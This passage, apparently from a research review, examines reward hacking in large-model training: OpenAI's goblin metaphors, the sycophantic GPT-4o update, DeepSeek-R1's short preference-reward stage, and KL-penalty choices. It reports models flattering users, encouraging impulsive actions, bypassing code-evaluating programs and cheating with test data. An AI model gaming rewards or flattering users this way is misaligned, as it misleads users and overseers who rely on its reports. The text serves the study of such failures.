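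OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which reinforcement learning makes the goblin metaphors more common, some of the model's outputs become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and fine-tuning makes the metaphors more common still. It found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. This agrees with the controlled experiments of Khalifa and colleagues, in which a few cheating examples in the fine-tuning data were enough to seed the exploit. The loop would also weaken a KL penalty, because a reference model fine-tuned on such examples would already use the metaphors often, so the penalty would hardly discourage them.

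OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored goblins, and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so for that model the company added an instruction to the prompt in Codex, its coding tool. None of these steps is among the five standard remedies.

OpenAI has stronger evidence that a faulty reward contributed to its models' habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures than that its repairs reduced the habit. Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's responses after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but this may only mean that users could no longer select the prompt that encouraged them. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy option and still mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI doesn't report repeating the training without the faulty reward, so we can't tell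 how much of the habit that reward caused or how much each repair removed.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

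OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its later account says the update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

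A weighted sum of rewards can behave this way even if the primary reward doesn't change. Suppose, in an invented example, that the primary reward gives a candid answer 1 point and a flattering answer 0, while user feedback gives the candid answer 0 and the flattering one 2. If feedback has 20% of the weight, the candid answer scores 0.8 and the flattering one 0.4. At 40%, the candid answer scores 0.6 and the flattering one 0.8, so training now favors flattery.

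Adding more scorers does not necessarily make a reward safer, because a new scorer with a consistent bias can outweigh an older one that was right. OpenAI's signals measured different qualities, so they were not an ensemble in the usual sense, but averaging them has the same weakness as averaging an ensemble.

OpenAI tested the update before release, but its tests were poor measures of the true reward. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it ran before launches tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to training, so a model that had learned to please raters would probably do well. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and now says that was the wrong decision.

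The rollback reliably removed the new behavior for users by restoring a model that didn't have it, but it also undid whatever the update had improved. The case is weak evidence about causes, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no runs that left out one change at a time. OpenAI promised to revise how it collects and weighs feedback, which is a change to the reward. Neither statement mentions a different KL penalty, learning rate or reward limit.

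### DeepSeek-R1's short final stage

The clearest case of a developer using a standard remedy against reward hacking comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a reasoning model of that name in two stages of reinforcement learning. In the second stage, which lasted 1,700 steps, automatic checks supplied the rewards for mathematics, code and logic. DeepSeek added general instructions, with rewards from models trained to recognize helpful and safe responses, only in the last 400 steps, because it had found that longer use of these preference-based rewards "may lead to reward hacking".

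DeepSeek supports this with a plot of a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising over several hundred steps while performance on competitive programming problems fell. The pattern resembles the curves of Gao and colleagues and suggests that the problem persists in a far larger training effort than theirs.

However, the two curves in DeepSeek's plot measure different skills, and the helpfulness reward model was never meant to judge competitive programming. Coding could have declined because the policy had learned to exploit the reward model, or because it was trained on general instructions, since training on one task often worsens performance on another. Distinguishing these explanations would require an independent measure of helpfulness. If people had also found the later responses less helpful, that would point to reward hacking. A short final stage limits the damage in either case,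 so DeepSeek's choice may have been sensible even if its explanation is incomplete.

DeepSeek also took other precautions, any of which could have reduced reward hacking:

- It used no reward models for reasoning tasks, because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training and because retraining them takes a lot of computation.
- It trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs in which the preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths overall, which should weaken the incentive for padding.
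- To label these pairs, it asked another of its models for four judgments of each, in random order, and kept only pairs with a clear difference in average score.
- The helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, so the policy could not raise that score by changing its reasoning alone.

If the finished model showed little reward hacking, the 400-step limit would deserve only part of the credit.

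The other settings did little to keep the policy near its starting point. In the first stage, DeepSeek used a KL weight of 0.001, the same as in the LeetCode experiments of Wong and colleagues, and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. It used the same weight and schedule for R1-Zero, a related model trained only with automatic checks. That run lasted 10,400 steps, or 26 rounds of 400. According to the theory behind reference resets, if each round had reached its optimum, the full run would have constrained the policy no more than a single round with a KL weight of about 0.00004.

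R1's first stage also had an unusually loose limit on how much each update could change the model. PPO commonly stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its earlier value, but DeepSeek set the limit at 11 times. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a tighter limit discards the gradients of many tokens and makes the model perform worse, although a looser one can make training unstable.

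The second stage kept most of the first stage's settings. If it also kept the schedule for replacing the reference model, a replacement would have come at step 1,600, 300 steps after the preference rewards began. The new reference model would have included any exploit the policy had learned by then. The stage's short length would therefore have been the main limit on the policy's exposure to the reward models.

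### Why developers leave out the KL penalty

Many developers of reasoning models use no KL penalty at all. Recent examples include *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for advanced science and mathematics problems; *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI; *GLM-4.5* (2025), on a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI; and *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025). Their reasons differ:

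| Report | Reason for leaving out the penalty | Support for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| *Aryabhata 2* | The policy and a reference model together did not fit in the memory of two H100 GPUs | A hardware limit |
| *Olmo 3* | Common practice, and the policy can change more freely | A statement that removal causes no over-optimization or instability |
| *GLM-4.5* | None given where it describes the algorithm | None given there |
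| *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* | The penalty pulled the policy back toward the reference model | Runs with and without the penalty |

None of these developers dropped the penalty in response to reward hacking. Gao and colleagues, however, set the penalty to zero in their other experiments because it had widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

Only Skywork's choice rests on a reported comparison. In the second stage of its training, the KL penalty made the policy's divergence from the reference model fall rapidly toward zero. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, adds that the 7B model's scores on a mathematics competition leveled off when the penalty was used. The comparison measures how much the model learned and does not test for exploits.

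Skywork's result is relevant to whether an operator can rescue a run. The divergence fell, so the policy must already have moved away from the reference model before the penalty reversed most of that movement. To remove an established exploit, an operator would need the same effect. In Skywork's case, though, the penalty apparently undid useful learning.

The survey also shows that good results without a KL penalty are poor evidence against it. It lists several projects that left the penalty out and performed well, but two others, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, kept it and reported substantial improvements. In another project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, comparison runs suggested that the penalty was unnecessary and could limit growth in response length. Developers of reasoning models often want longer responses because the model uses the extra tokens to work through the problem. An operator whose reward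 model favors length, however, might want the penalty because it could limit that growth.

The Chinese developer Moonshot kept a related term in training its model Kimi K2. For each response, the training loss is

(r − r̄ − τ log(π(y|x) / π_old(y|x)))²

where r is the response's reward, r̄ is the average reward for that prompt, and τ sets the strength of the term. The loss is zero when the log ratio equals (r − r̄)/τ, so a larger τ means a smaller change. But π_old is the policy that wrote the current batch of responses, not a fixed reference model. The term slows each change, as PPO's limit does, and leaves the total distance unlimited. Moonshot's stated purpose was stable learning.

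Ackermann and colleagues cite *GLM-4.5* and *Olmo 3* as examples of a trend toward dropping the KL penalty when rewards are rule-based, and warn that dropping it risks reward hacking when rewards come from reward models or AI judges. Their own mathematics runs support the warning about judges. The developers' reports don't contradict it, because they mainly concern tasks with automatic checks. *GLM-4.5*, for example, focuses on mathematics, code and science partly because rewards there are precise.

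*Olmo 3* states that removing the KL penalty causes no over-optimization. That may well be true of the automatic checks used to train that model, but it may not hold for others, because automatic checks can have loopholes too. In the UK AI Security Institute's coding experiments, a model of the same family learned the exploits with or without a light KL penalty. Whether a check has an exploit the policy can find seems to matter more than whether the operator adds a penalty of that size.

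The way *Aryabhata 2* combines its rewards is more directly relevant to reward hacking than its lack of a penalty. It multiplies the reward for accuracy by the reward for correct formatting, so a well-formatted wrong answer need not earn anything. R1-Zero added the two rewards, which lets a policy earn part of the total from formatting alone, as the 0.5B model of Ackermann and colleagues did. Multiplying has a disadvantage on hard problems, because if accuracy is either 0 or 1, a group of all-wrong answers gives no learning signal, even about formatting.

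### Selective disclosure and missing controls

The published cases are not a random sample of what happens in training. OpenAI's two accounts both concern behavior that users had noticed, which gave the company a reason to explain itself. A developer that raises the KL penalty mid-run and sees an exploit disappear may have no reason to publish anything. The lack of such reports therefore doesn't show that the standard remedies fail at large scale, or even that developers seldom use them.

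Wong and colleagues' examples of reward hacking in frontier models include the goblins, the sycophantic GPT-4o, models that bypassed the programs evaluating their code, and an Anthropic report of cheating on machine-learning tasks by using the test data. This is good evidence that reward hacking also occurs outside small models in artificial environments. But the list doesn't describe how the developers responded, so it isn't evidence for or against any remedy.

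Developers also have to fix problems quickly, so they change several things at once. For OpenAI, filtering the data and removing the reward together was a better way to get rid of goblins than testing each change separately. A researcher who wants to know which change worked needs to test them separately, with several seeds for each condition, which is slower.

Cost does not fully excuse the lack of controls. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that training R1 cost the equivalent of $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the model it started from. DeepSeek could have returned to step 1,300 of the second stage and trained two copies for 800 steps each, one with preference rewards and one without. The two runs would have totaled 1,600 steps, fewer than the stage itself took. Comparing human ratings of the two copies' helpfulness at several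 checkpoints could have shown whether the reward models were being exploited and whether 400 steps was a good place to stop.

When branching the full training run to compare settings is too expensive, a developer can compare them on a smaller model first. Zhipu AI did this for some of its training methods, and *GLM-4.5* notes that the comparison curves come from a smaller experimental model. The results may not hold for the full-sized model, since the right setting can depend on model size.
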